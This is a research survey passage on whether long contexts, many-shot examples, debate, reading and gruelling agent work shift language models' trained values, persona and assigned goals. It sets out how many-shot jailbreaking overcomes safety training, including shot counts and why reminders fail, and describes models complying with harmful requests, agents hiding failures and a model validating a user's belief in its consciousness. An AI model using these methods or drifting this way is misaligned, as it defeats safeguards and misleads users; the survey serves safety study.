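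These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured them for a real value. A trained tendency might be so strong that the alternative starts at odds of one in a million, or −13.8 in log-odds. If each shot multiplies the odds by 1.1, it adds ln(1.1) ≈ 0.095 to the log-odds, so reaching even odds takes 13.8/0.095, or about 145 shots. If the total gain in log-odds is instead 0.5 times the square root of the number of shots, it takes (13.8/0.5)², or about 760. In the third row, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of shots.

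| Total gain after *N* shots | Shots to even odds from one in a million | Shots to even odds from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 · *N* | about 145 | about 218 |
| 0.5 · √*N* | about 760 | about 1,720 |
| 2 · ln(*N* + 1) | about 1,000 | about 31,600 |

Making the prior a thousand times stronger raises the number of shots needed by only half in the first row, because a factor of a thousand is 6.9 in log-odds, which 73 more shots can supply. The number slightly more than doubles in the second row and rises more than thirtyfold in the third. At 500 tokens a shot, 1,720 shots would fit in a million-token window, while 31,600 would need almost 16 million tokens. How the gain grows therefore matters much more than how strong the tendency was at the start.

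The change would also be sudden. In the straight-line case, the model shows the new behaviour in about one in 8,500 tries after 50 shots, 1.4 per cent of tries after 100, and almost 99 per cent after 190. A developer who tested only up to 50 shots would probably not see the new behaviour.

By the same arithmetic, a reminder of the rules can stop working once the context contains enough shots. Suppose the reminder lowers the total by 5. After 150 shots the total is about +0.5, so the reminder brings it down to about −4.5 and restores the trained behaviour. After 250 shots the total is about +10, so the reminder only brings it down to about +5 and the behaviour barely changes.

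Two things could prevent the crossover. The total effect of the shots might level off. If the first shot added 1 and each later one added 90 per cent as much as the one before, the total could never exceed 10, and no context would be long enough to overcome a trained tendency stronger than that. The context may also contain evidence for the trained behaviour. If a model gives both kinds of evidence equal weight, an agent that has reported nine failures for every one it hid has accumulated much more evidence for honesty than against it.

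### Whether safety training changes the start or the rate

Researchers first used harmless sorting tasks to study whether context can override training. They gave models examples with flipped labels, such as cheerful sentences marked "negative", and checked whether the models followed the examples or the ordinary meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) showed that large models could follow the flipped labels while small ones mostly could not. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that instruction training had weakened this ability. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that learning of flipped labels levelled off, and that even with the longest inputs, models were less certain about flipped labels than about normal ones.

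Those experiments used fairly short contexts. Agarwal and colleagues reported in *Many-shot in-context learning* (2024) that many examples could override pretraining biases that a few examples could not. Bigelow and colleagues later tested Llama on one of that paper's tasks, financial news with permuted labels, and found that it needed many more examples than it had for the personas. But examples in context don't always override a bias. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), learning from context alone still did very badly on a navigation puzzle with its yes and no answers swapped.

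Also in 2024, Anil and colleagues, in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, measured the effect for behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent. As the number of examples grew, up to hundreds, harmful responses became more likely, and the negative logarithm of their probability fell along a power law. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The line's intercept reflects how improbable the response is at the start, and its slope shows how quickly that improbability falls as examples are added.

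Safety training seemed to change only the intercept, in which case a longer context can always make up the difference. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reported that harmless tasks followed the same kind of power law, and that larger models often needed fewer examples. Fine-tuning a model against this weakness "merely delayed" the harmful responses. These results suggest that the effect comes from in-context learning in general, which developers don't want to remove because it is one of the most useful things models do.

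*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that training can also change the slope. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which showed the assistant returning to good behaviour after a long run of bad examples. After this training, harmful responses no longer became more probable as examples accumulated on three of the four test sets. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples, so the training had not made it ignore its context.

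On the remaining test set, the slope became shallower but did not vanish. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the examples would overcome the model's trained tendency at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which was four times its context window. A million-token window could hold about thirty times that many tokens. The pair's longest tests had only 48 shots, and a line that is flat over that range may not stay flat over several thousand.

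Newer models differ widely. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open models with up to 128 examples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B barely changed, but Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B complied with more harmful requests as the share of harmful examples rose. Dai and Patel suspect that GPT-OSS-20B was trained to resist long runs of harmful examples, which would fit what Ackerman and Panickssery found.

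Dai and Patel also mixed in examples of an assistant helping with ordinary requests. They fitted the log-odds of harmful compliance with

β₀ + β₁ · ln(*N*ₕ + 1) + β₂ · ln(*N*ᵦ + 1)

where *N*ₕ is the number of harmful examples, *N*ᵦ is the number of ordinary ones and the β's are fitted constants. This is the slow, logarithmic kind of growth in the last row of the worked example. For Gemma β₂ was −0.20 and for Llama −0.18, which means that 63 ordinary examples would roughly halve the odds of harmful compliance. OLMo showed no clear effect, and in GPT-OSS ordinary examples made compliance very slightly more likely.

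This dilution matters for long runs because most of what an agent reads and writes is ordinary work. A few lapses in a week of good conduct are very different from an unbroken series of bad examples. However, Dai and Patel found that the order of the examples had a large effect, and the most recent ones counted most. An ideal observer who treated the examples as independent draws from one pattern would ignore their order. If agents behave like these models, a recent cluster of lapses could outweigh a long good record.

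A long enough context does not always override training. Whether it does seems to depend on whether developers trained the model to keep the particular disposition over long contexts. They have an obvious reason to do this for refusing dangerous requests, but they may have done much less of it for dispositions such as how the model balances honesty against finishing a job.

### Whether the change reaches unrelated tasks

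In most of these experiments the final question resembles the examples, so they don't test whether the effect spreads to unrelated questions. The best evidence on that comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples in the context could do the same without changing the weights. They gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area, then asked harmless questions on other topics.

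With 16 examples, between 1 and 24 per cent of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent it.

Even the highest rate is well below the one-half cut-off for reach, but bad answers to a quarter of unrelated questions would still be a serious failure. The small number of examples is also surprising, because simply adding up the evidence from each one, starting from very long odds, would predict almost no effect after two or even sixteen.

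One possible explanation is that a bad example is evidence about the assistant's whole character as well as about one habit. A careless or malicious assistant would give bad answers in many areas, so a little evidence for that character could affect answers in all of them. Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow the context. In support, they found that telling models to prioritise safety reduced misaligned answers and telling them to prioritise the context increased them. The two explanations are compatible. The effect of the safety instruction also suggests that a plain reminder can weaken the change, so the change is at best partly resistant to correction.

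### How much one conclusion weighs

An agent that decides finishing its task matters more than honesty may write that conclusion down only once. The evidence in the worked example comes in hundreds of separate shots, so it isn't clear how many shots one written conclusion counts as.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured something close to this with coin tosses. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both expect heads half the time. If both began with no view about the coin and now see another head, their estimates rise to 60 and 51 per cent. Li and colleagues call the current estimate the content of a belief. The belief's weight is the number of new observations it is worth.

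Nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, were shown the results of 64 tosses, sometimes as a full record and sometimes as a one-line summary of the counts. They then saw 16 new tosses, and the amount they revised their estimates showed how much weight they had given the earlier results. An ideal observer would give either version the weight of 64 tosses. The models gave the record a weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Proprietary models did better on the whole. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both versions a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave the record.

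The weight that models gave to bare statements was even less predictable. Li and colleagues gave six of the open models a probability of heads for the coin, either as a source's report or as an instruction. When asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, five models gave the report as much weight as 11 to 288 observed tosses, and the sixth did not revise the reported probability at all. None of the six revised the probability when it came as an instruction. When asked only about the next toss, all six revised the reported probability and four revised the instructed one.

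One sentence can therefore outweigh a great many observations or have very little effect, depending on its wording and the question the model has to answer. "I now think finishing matters more" might work like a report that later evidence can correct, while "From now on, put finishing first" might work like an instruction that evidence hardly affects. This extrapolates from beliefs about coin flips to values. No developer has trained a model to resist believing that a coin favours heads, but a conclusion about honesty has to overcome a trained disposition as well as later evidence.

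Li and colleagues also found a simple remedy in their setting, which was to have models reason first and write out the counts. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. They propose that models keep no running tally of the evidence behind a belief, and instead reweigh it from whatever text is in front of them. If so, an agent that rereads its conclusion along with the weak argument for it could give the conclusion little weight, but if it rereads only the conclusion, it can't see that the argument was weak.

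An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from its own conclusion, because the conclusion contains no information it didn't already have. But a working agent has to give its notes some weight, and finding out how much requires experiments on text that models wrote themselves.

### Why repetition should add little

An agent on a long run may restate its conclusion in plans, progress notes and messages. These restatements shouldn't each count as a new shot, because they all come from the same piece of reasoning. If they did, 145 of them would be enough in the straight-line example.

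Statisticians have a formula for this, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent sources. A hundred sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. However many there are, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, and exact copies, with a correlation of 1, are worth one source between them. An agent's restatements of its own conclusion are probably close to that limit.

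Models don't always discount copies properly. Shao and colleagues gave four current models six reports about an unknown fact, three from each of two sources, and disclosed how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. They then told the models to count each source only once. For Claude Haiku 5.5, this improved the answers when the reports were copies and made them worse when the reports were independent. The improvement suggests that Haiku had been giving copies too much weight without the instruction. With independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly. Their errors rose by almost precisely the amount expected if their earlier answers had been right, so their answers without the instruction must have been very good in that condition.

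Copies of a claim can look like independent confirmation when they are worded differently. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models accepted far more false claims when the claims appeared in three reports rather than one, even when told that the reports shared one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took this information into account. Without it, Gemini accepted 76 per cent of claims after three identical copies and all of them after three reports in different words. An agent that restates a conclusion usually words it differently each time, so its notes may look more like independent reports than copies.

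*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's errors more often when the errors matched answers they already found plausible. This is a concern for agents because a conclusion that an agent reached by itself is likely to be one it finds plausible. Agreement within a team of agents is also weak evidence, because agents that run on the same model and read the same documents tend to make the same mistakes. The paper also found signs that most models are sensitive to at least some kinds of shared source, which is somewhat reassuring.

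### What gets lost in a long context

The formulas assume the model can use every shot, however far back it is, but context rot makes that unrealistic. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents 15 office-style tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from emails and course pages. They kept each task the same but increased the material the agent had to read from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96 per cent of the tasks at the shortest length and 15 per cent at the longest. GPT-5.2 fell from 72 to 21 per cent.

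Some of the decline, but not all of it, happened because the material overflowed the models' context windows. GPT-5.2's success rate was only 39 per cent at 128,000 tokens, although its average run used about 141,000 tokens of a 400,000-token window. When it could process tool results in code, so that less text entered its context, its success rate rose to 49 per cent. These are late-2025 models, and newer ones may do much better.

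Several of the failures could be mistaken for a change of values. With more text, agents more often ignored explicit instructions, such as keeping a file's column names. They also stopped searching too early and changed figures they had read correctly. In one run, an agent found a vibration reading of 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

This unreliability should make evidence add up more slowly, because examples scattered through hundreds of thousands of tokens may count for less than the same examples in a short prompt. It could also weaken the influence of the parts of the context that support the trained behaviour, such as the operator's rules at the start. A short conclusion near the end might then have more influence than the formulas predict, even though the evidence for it is no stronger.

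*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that length can affect parts of the same task differently. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time, keeping a running count and flagging any record it had seen before. It made mistakes in recognising repeats on about 0.2 per cent of steps in the first half and 1.1 per cent in the second, partly because some repeats were by then hundreds of steps apart. The count never went wrong in 8,000 steps. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs, while the model's handling of individual records hardly changed.

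The count survived without the extra text because the latest value was always in the model's previous answer, and a wrong value that Serval planted there persisted in the same way. To recognise a repeat, the model had to find something much further back. A brief conclusion that an agent copies from note to note is more like the count, while the hundreds of examples in the scaling formulas are more like the old records. Length may therefore weaken a conclusion that an agent keeps restating much less than it weakens the original evidence for or against it.

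## What long conversations and long reading do to stated views and character

Unlike many-shot prompts, most long contexts contain arguments, documents, bug reports and small talk, so any change they cause in a model's values is a side effect. Experiments on such contexts mostly measure the opinions a model states or how it talks about itself, and both are easy to overinterpret.

Suppose a user spends an hour arguing that animal testing is wrong, and the model ends up agreeing. If its view has changed, it should pick a supplier that avoids animal testing in a later task where the user leaves the choice open. If it is only agreeing with the user, it should switch sides as soon as someone with the opposite opinion takes over, even without a new argument. If only its manner has changed, its wording might shift from "many people object to this" to "I hate the idea", but it would still pick the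 same supplier as it would in a fresh session.

### Ten rounds of argument with another model

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same question before and after a task that filled their contexts. In the first set of tests, the task was a discussion with a model from another developer about one of 30 moral dilemmas or 30 safety queries. One dilemma was whether a city should let artists hold a loud protest performance before they had all their permits. The safety queries were requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In some runs both models argued their own side, while in others one model tried to persuade the other with an assigned technique, such as citing facts, evoking empathy or naming respected people who agreed.

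After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its answer on 54.7 per cent of the questions, and on 72.7 per cent when the other model relied on facts. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9 and 27.2 per cent. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, the debates moved GPT-5 an average of 29 points from its starting position, and the other three models between 13 and 19 points.

Some of these changes could be chance. A model that supports one side 60 per cent of the time would contradict itself in 48 per cent of pairs of answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) even if nobody argued with it in between. The main results don't include a baseline for this. However, chance alone can't explain a rate above 50 per cent, so the factual arguments, at least, clearly changed GPT-5's answers. Claude's 25 per cent is harder to interpret because it is below that limit.

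The models were also likely to change their answers on these questions. Geng and colleagues wanted dilemmas with no obviously correct answer and safety queries that divided the models. A model that favours one side 60 per cent of the time has log-odds of only about 0.4 for that side, compared with 13.8 in the earlier worked example, so one good argument could change its answer. Some of the changes were probably in the direction that safety training favours, because Claude often refused the safety queries and so was more likely to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. So although GPT-5's result is above the one-half cut-off for strength, it is weak evidence that debate can overcome a firmly trained disposition.

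### Reading when nobody is trying to persuade

In a second set of tests, the models read and summarised political texts of up to 80,000 words. The texts covered 14 topics and figures, half more conservative and half more progressive, and included *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. Before and after reading, the models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics.

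Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2 per cent of the questions, the most of the six models. The other five changed between 6.7 and 18.4 per cent. Stated views consistently moved towards the politics of the text, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. Conservative texts had a larger effect, which Geng and colleagues think is because the models started out fairly progressive and had more room to move in a conservative direction.

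When the models researched the same subjects on the web instead, they changed only 2 to 11 per cent of their answers. The research agents mostly collected short excerpts and summaries, so their contexts held much less of the original writing. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts for the two conservative books that Geng and colleagues examined at 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. With two progressive books, a shift either appeared early or didn't appear at all.

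To find out which parts of a text changed the answers, they took a small selection of texts and questions and masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 still changed 90 per cent of its answers after conservative texts, the same as with nothing masked. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information about the topic. The results are less clear-cut, because Grok also changed 90 per cent of its answers when given only the 50 most relevant sentences. For Grok, either the framing or the relevant sentences seem to have been enough without the other. DeepSeek V3.1 changed few answers with any version of the texts.

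The masking result is some evidence that a text can influence a model's views beyond the subjects it directly discusses, since it could still change the model's answer on a subject after the most relevant passages were removed. But the result only shows this influence extending from one political question to another. Nobody tested whether a model that had read 80,000 words of political philosophy would treat a supplier or a failed check differently.

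### How far actions followed statements

Geng and colleagues also gave the models choices in which each option implied a position, such as whether to use plastic or reusable utensils, or whether to move a ventilator to a patient with better prospects. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position each action favoured.

| Model | Statements changed after debate | Actions changed after debate | Statements changed after reading | Actions changed after reading |
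|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Actions changed too, but not at the same rate as statements. After debate, Claude's actions changed much more often than its statements, while GPT-5's actions changed less often than its statements. The persuasion technique significantly affected what both models said but not what they did. Their statements changed in the first few rounds and then settled, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An agent's early answers about its views could therefore give false reassurance about what it will do later.

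These are overall rates, so a model might have changed its statements on some questions and its actions on others. The actions are still better evidence of a changed view than the statements, because the model had to choose something. They are weaker evidence than the hospital agent's choice, since picking reusable utensils means giving up very little. Geng and colleagues measured the changes right after the debate or the reading and left open how long the changes last, so the experiment does not test resistance.

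### Agreement with the other speaker

A model that gives in during a debate might only be accommodating whoever is arguing with it. *Model vs. User* (2026) measured the values that models expressed over several turns with a user. Even without steering, the assistants expressed their values strongly in the first turn, then more mildly, in line with the user's influence. In one condition, four steering methods all pushed an assistant towards valuing power during the first few turns. With one method, the effect had reversed by the seventh turn, and the assistant again favoured universalism, its default.

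Gradual accommodation could explain some of the shifts in the debates. It is a less obvious explanation for the reading results, because no one was arguing. A model could still infer that a person who wants a summary of a conservative book is probably conservative, and answer the survey to match. Researchers could test for accommodation by introducing a new user with the opposite opinion after the debate or the reading and checking whether the model's choices shifted toward that opinion.

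Repeated conversation doesn't always change a model's values much. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played characters with value profiles taken from survey data and talked to each other repeatedly. In the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B, 6.4 per cent of the characters ended up with a different overall position from the one they had shown in their first two conversations. Because the researchers assigned these values to the characters, the result measures how well a model keeps to a role. It still suggests that the large shifts in GPT-5 came from sustained argument rather than from conversation alone.

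### Changes of manner during coding sessions

Early research on persona drift also studied assigned characters. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that a 2024 paper by Li, Liu and others found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the explanation they suggested, attention decay, in which the instructions at the start lose influence relative to the text after them as the conversation grows.

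An assigned character that fades in this way is almost the opposite of context overriding training. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes other research in which models that lost track of a user's rules eventually returned to their default behaviour. The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues collected provide the most evidence on the separate question of whether the default itself can change.

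The researchers copied each session at chosen points, asked the copy a question and then discarded the copy, so the questions could not affect the session itself. Their main measure used five questions, including "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (the model talks as if it had personal tastes and experiences) to 3 (it answers in the usual assistant manner). The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler minus the average score after the real session.

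Ding and colleagues first gave 23 models the same long session, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Gaps varied widely even within one company, from close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models varied just as much in a September 2026 extension that used other sessions, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. A Claude model had written the transcript that all 23 models read, so models from other companies may partly have been picking up Claude's manner.

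The overall size of the effect also depends on which model scores it. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but the averages from five judge models ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so the judges disagreed about whether Sonnet 5 had drifted at all. They agreed that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Simple counts of features such as hedging phrases, which need no judge, also showed a shift in the session that the 23 models read.

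This appears to be a change of manner. The models still gave ordinary answers to "Are you a person?", and their answers to factual questions such as seven times eight were essentially unchanged. Ding and colleagues also replaced the real session with shuffled text from it or with an unrelated real session, and the shift was about the same size. If a model had reached a conclusion during the session, the effect would depend on what happened in that session, but it seems to need only a long stretch of realistic agent work.

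The changed manner does cause problems for software that expects a bare command. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction and no formatting, the four older Claude models broke the rule more often after a real session than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. This also shows that the change isn't limited to questions about the model itself. But no test made a model choose between two things it favoured, so the results can't show how strong those preferences are.

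### What happens inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for persona drift in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 240 questions in 275 different roles, from consultant to ghost, and as the normal assistant. They then calculated

assistant axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the other roles

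This gives a direction in the model's activations. A response's position along that direction indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

Next, other AI models played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one longer case study, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen was cautious at first but later told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

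Moving away from the assistant end can affect conduct as well as tone. When Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next, models further from the assistant end complied more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. They also prevented activations from moving too far, with the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where *h* is the activations, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If the position falls below *τ*, the rule adds back the difference, and otherwise it does nothing. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a dangerous role by almost 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of ability. So the position on the axis does seem to influence whether a model refuses, which is closer to a value than a favourite programming language is.

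Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models in character, whereas Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions, but the two groups measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the models were working on code, and Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask personal questions. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis, its answers to those questions did not return to normal, and their scores fell slightly. The way a model talks about itself can apparently change separately from its position on the axis, so neither fully measures its character.

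### Whether drift builds up

Drift mostly doesn't grow as a session gets longer, which suggests it isn't a slow accumulation of evidence. Across the 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues found that the gap was already there at the first measurement and shrank slightly over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 after a single step, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none after five steps and a gap of 0.68 after 25.

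Most of those measurements used a stretch of about 30,000 characters of the session (perhaps 7,500 tokens), which would hide any growth that depends on length alone. A repeat with the full text also found no growth. The change from start to end was 0.01, although the uncertainty ranged from −0.17 to 0.18.

Compaction didn't reset the drift either. Over 169 compactions the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance as too small to matter. Any realistic agent session produces the same manner, so the work before and after a compaction would produce it whatever the summary preserved. The result therefore doesn't show that a conclusion survived the summary.

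Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift generally settles at a steady level. They studied drift from a user's instructions, which they distinguish from drift in values. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns as three bullet points in an academic tone, while new messages pushed them to be chattier. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. They then fitted

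*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* · *D*ₜ

where *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*. If *b* is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a fall, and the divergence stops changing on average at *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a steady level of about 20.4.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back, but random variation could also produce it. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed level, with each turn independent of the last, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The fitted slope would then be −1, and the formula would explain half of the variation in the changes. For Llama-3.1-70B, the slope was −1.05 and the formula explained 49 per cent of the variation. The data, from a very short run of eight turns, therefore support a steady level but give little reason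 to think that anything actively restores it.

The activation study by Lu and colleagues also suggests that a model's position on the assistant axis depends more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was before. The user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. A long philosophical conversation keeps a model far from its usual character largely because the user keeps sending philosophical messages.

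These results are quite different from the many-shot curves, which kept rising over hundreds of examples. This is possibly because the first few steps of a session establish what kind of conversation it is, and further steps of the same kind add almost nothing. The main exception is the actions in Geng and colleagues' debates, which kept changing over ten rounds. Each round of those debates could bring a new argument.

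### How easily a reminder reverses it

Ding and colleagues inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens late in the sessions. It included an example of a bare command and a statement that the assistant has no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user. With Claude Sonnet 5, the reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Its effect was still present about 100 messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

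The reminder worked partly because it supplied the answers. A model that has just been told it has no preferences can hardly name a favourite language and still follow the instruction. To check this, Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of the same form about converting units, which has nothing to do with the assistant's character. That alone raised the score to 2.00. So about a third of the improvement came from a short, disciplined exchange of any kind and the rest from the reminder's content, but either way the drifted manner was easy to change.

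Ordinary requests can have a similar effect. In another of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the first message had Qwen play a broker who deals in inside information, and Qwen gave unethical advice in that role. The user then asked a series of practical questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, without reminding Qwen of any rule. Qwen's activations moved back into the normal assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the reruns.

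Reminders were less reliable in Dongre and colleagues' experiments. With the simulated customers, restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. With reminders, the steady level in their fitted formula fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for Llama-3.1-70B.

No one appears to have run the equivalent test on the changed opinions. After GPT-5 gives up its position on a moral dilemma, a researcher could remind it of its original reasons and see which side it takes. That would be more informative than another test of manner, because a changed opinion might be much harder to reverse while the arguments supporting it are still in the context.

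### Whether gruelling work changes political attitudes

Early in 2026, Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen tested whether the work itself can shift an agent's views. They describe the experiment in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently:

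- **Work**: the manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong.
- **Pay**: it was equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a bias towards a system operated by humans.
- **Management**: the manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes**: some agents heard that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

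Afterwards the agents answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7. Those given repetitive work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, and the largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and treatment made no big difference. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, repetitive work also increased support for redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models showed no such change.

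The shifts were small, about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points. The researchers also report an effect size of −0.6 for Sonnet 4.5, which is usually considered medium to large. This measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. A model gives similar answers each time it fills in a survey, so the spread is small and even a slight shift produces a large d. If Sonnet's average moved by 0.3 points, for instance, the spread would be only about 0.5. The effect size here means that the shift is easy to detect, but the shift itself is small, and ThePrint's headline *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’* (2026) greatly overstates it.

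The effect does extend somewhat beyond the task, since summarising technical documents has nothing to do with labour unions, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that the effect is strong. An agent gives up nothing by agreeing slightly more with a survey statement, and the researchers left for a later study whether such agents would shirk or sabotage their work. They also found clear signs in the agents' writing that some of them knew they were in an experiment. An agent that recognises a story about a mistreated worker may simply continue it, and the researchers accept that "roleplaying" is an accurate description. The agents given repetitive work also had longer conversations, full of rejection, so it isn't clear whether tedium, length or unexplained criticism caused the effect.

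No one argued back or reminded the agents of their usual views, so we don't know whether the shift in their attitudes would have survived either. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future instance, which then did the easier version of the work. Notes from agents that had done the gruelling work shifted their successors' attitudes in the same direction on average, even though the notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described the job.

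## Whether agents keep an assigned goal over long runs

Unlike most experiments on long conversations, research on goal drift records what agents do, whether they are handling money, patients or program code. But in nearly all of this research, a researcher wrote the goal into the prompt. An agent could lose such a goal without any change in the values it learned in training.

### A fund manager under pressure

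Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to assign each agent a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each step was one financial quarter, in which the agent read an update and bought and sold shares. The shares came in two groups, one for each goal, so the agent couldn't serve both goals with the same money.

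The researchers then pushed the agents towards the other goal. An agent meant to cut emissions might read that rival funds were doing better, or get an email about pensioners who needed higher returns. No message contained an order to change goals. Once an agent started to drift, it also received good news about its new strategy. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train for, and blunt demands worked less well.

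The main drift score compares a run under pressure with one without it:

drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal without pressure − share spent on it under pressure

If an agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that fit its assigned goal without pressure, and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

Every model drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should completely ignore the other goal.

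A harder version used that emphatic wording but gave the agent two goals in sequence. The agent had to pursue profit until the firm managed $5 billion, detect when that happened, and then minimise emissions for the rest of the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the switch even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which took more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 such runs its purchases never drifted, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Across the models, failure to sell old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

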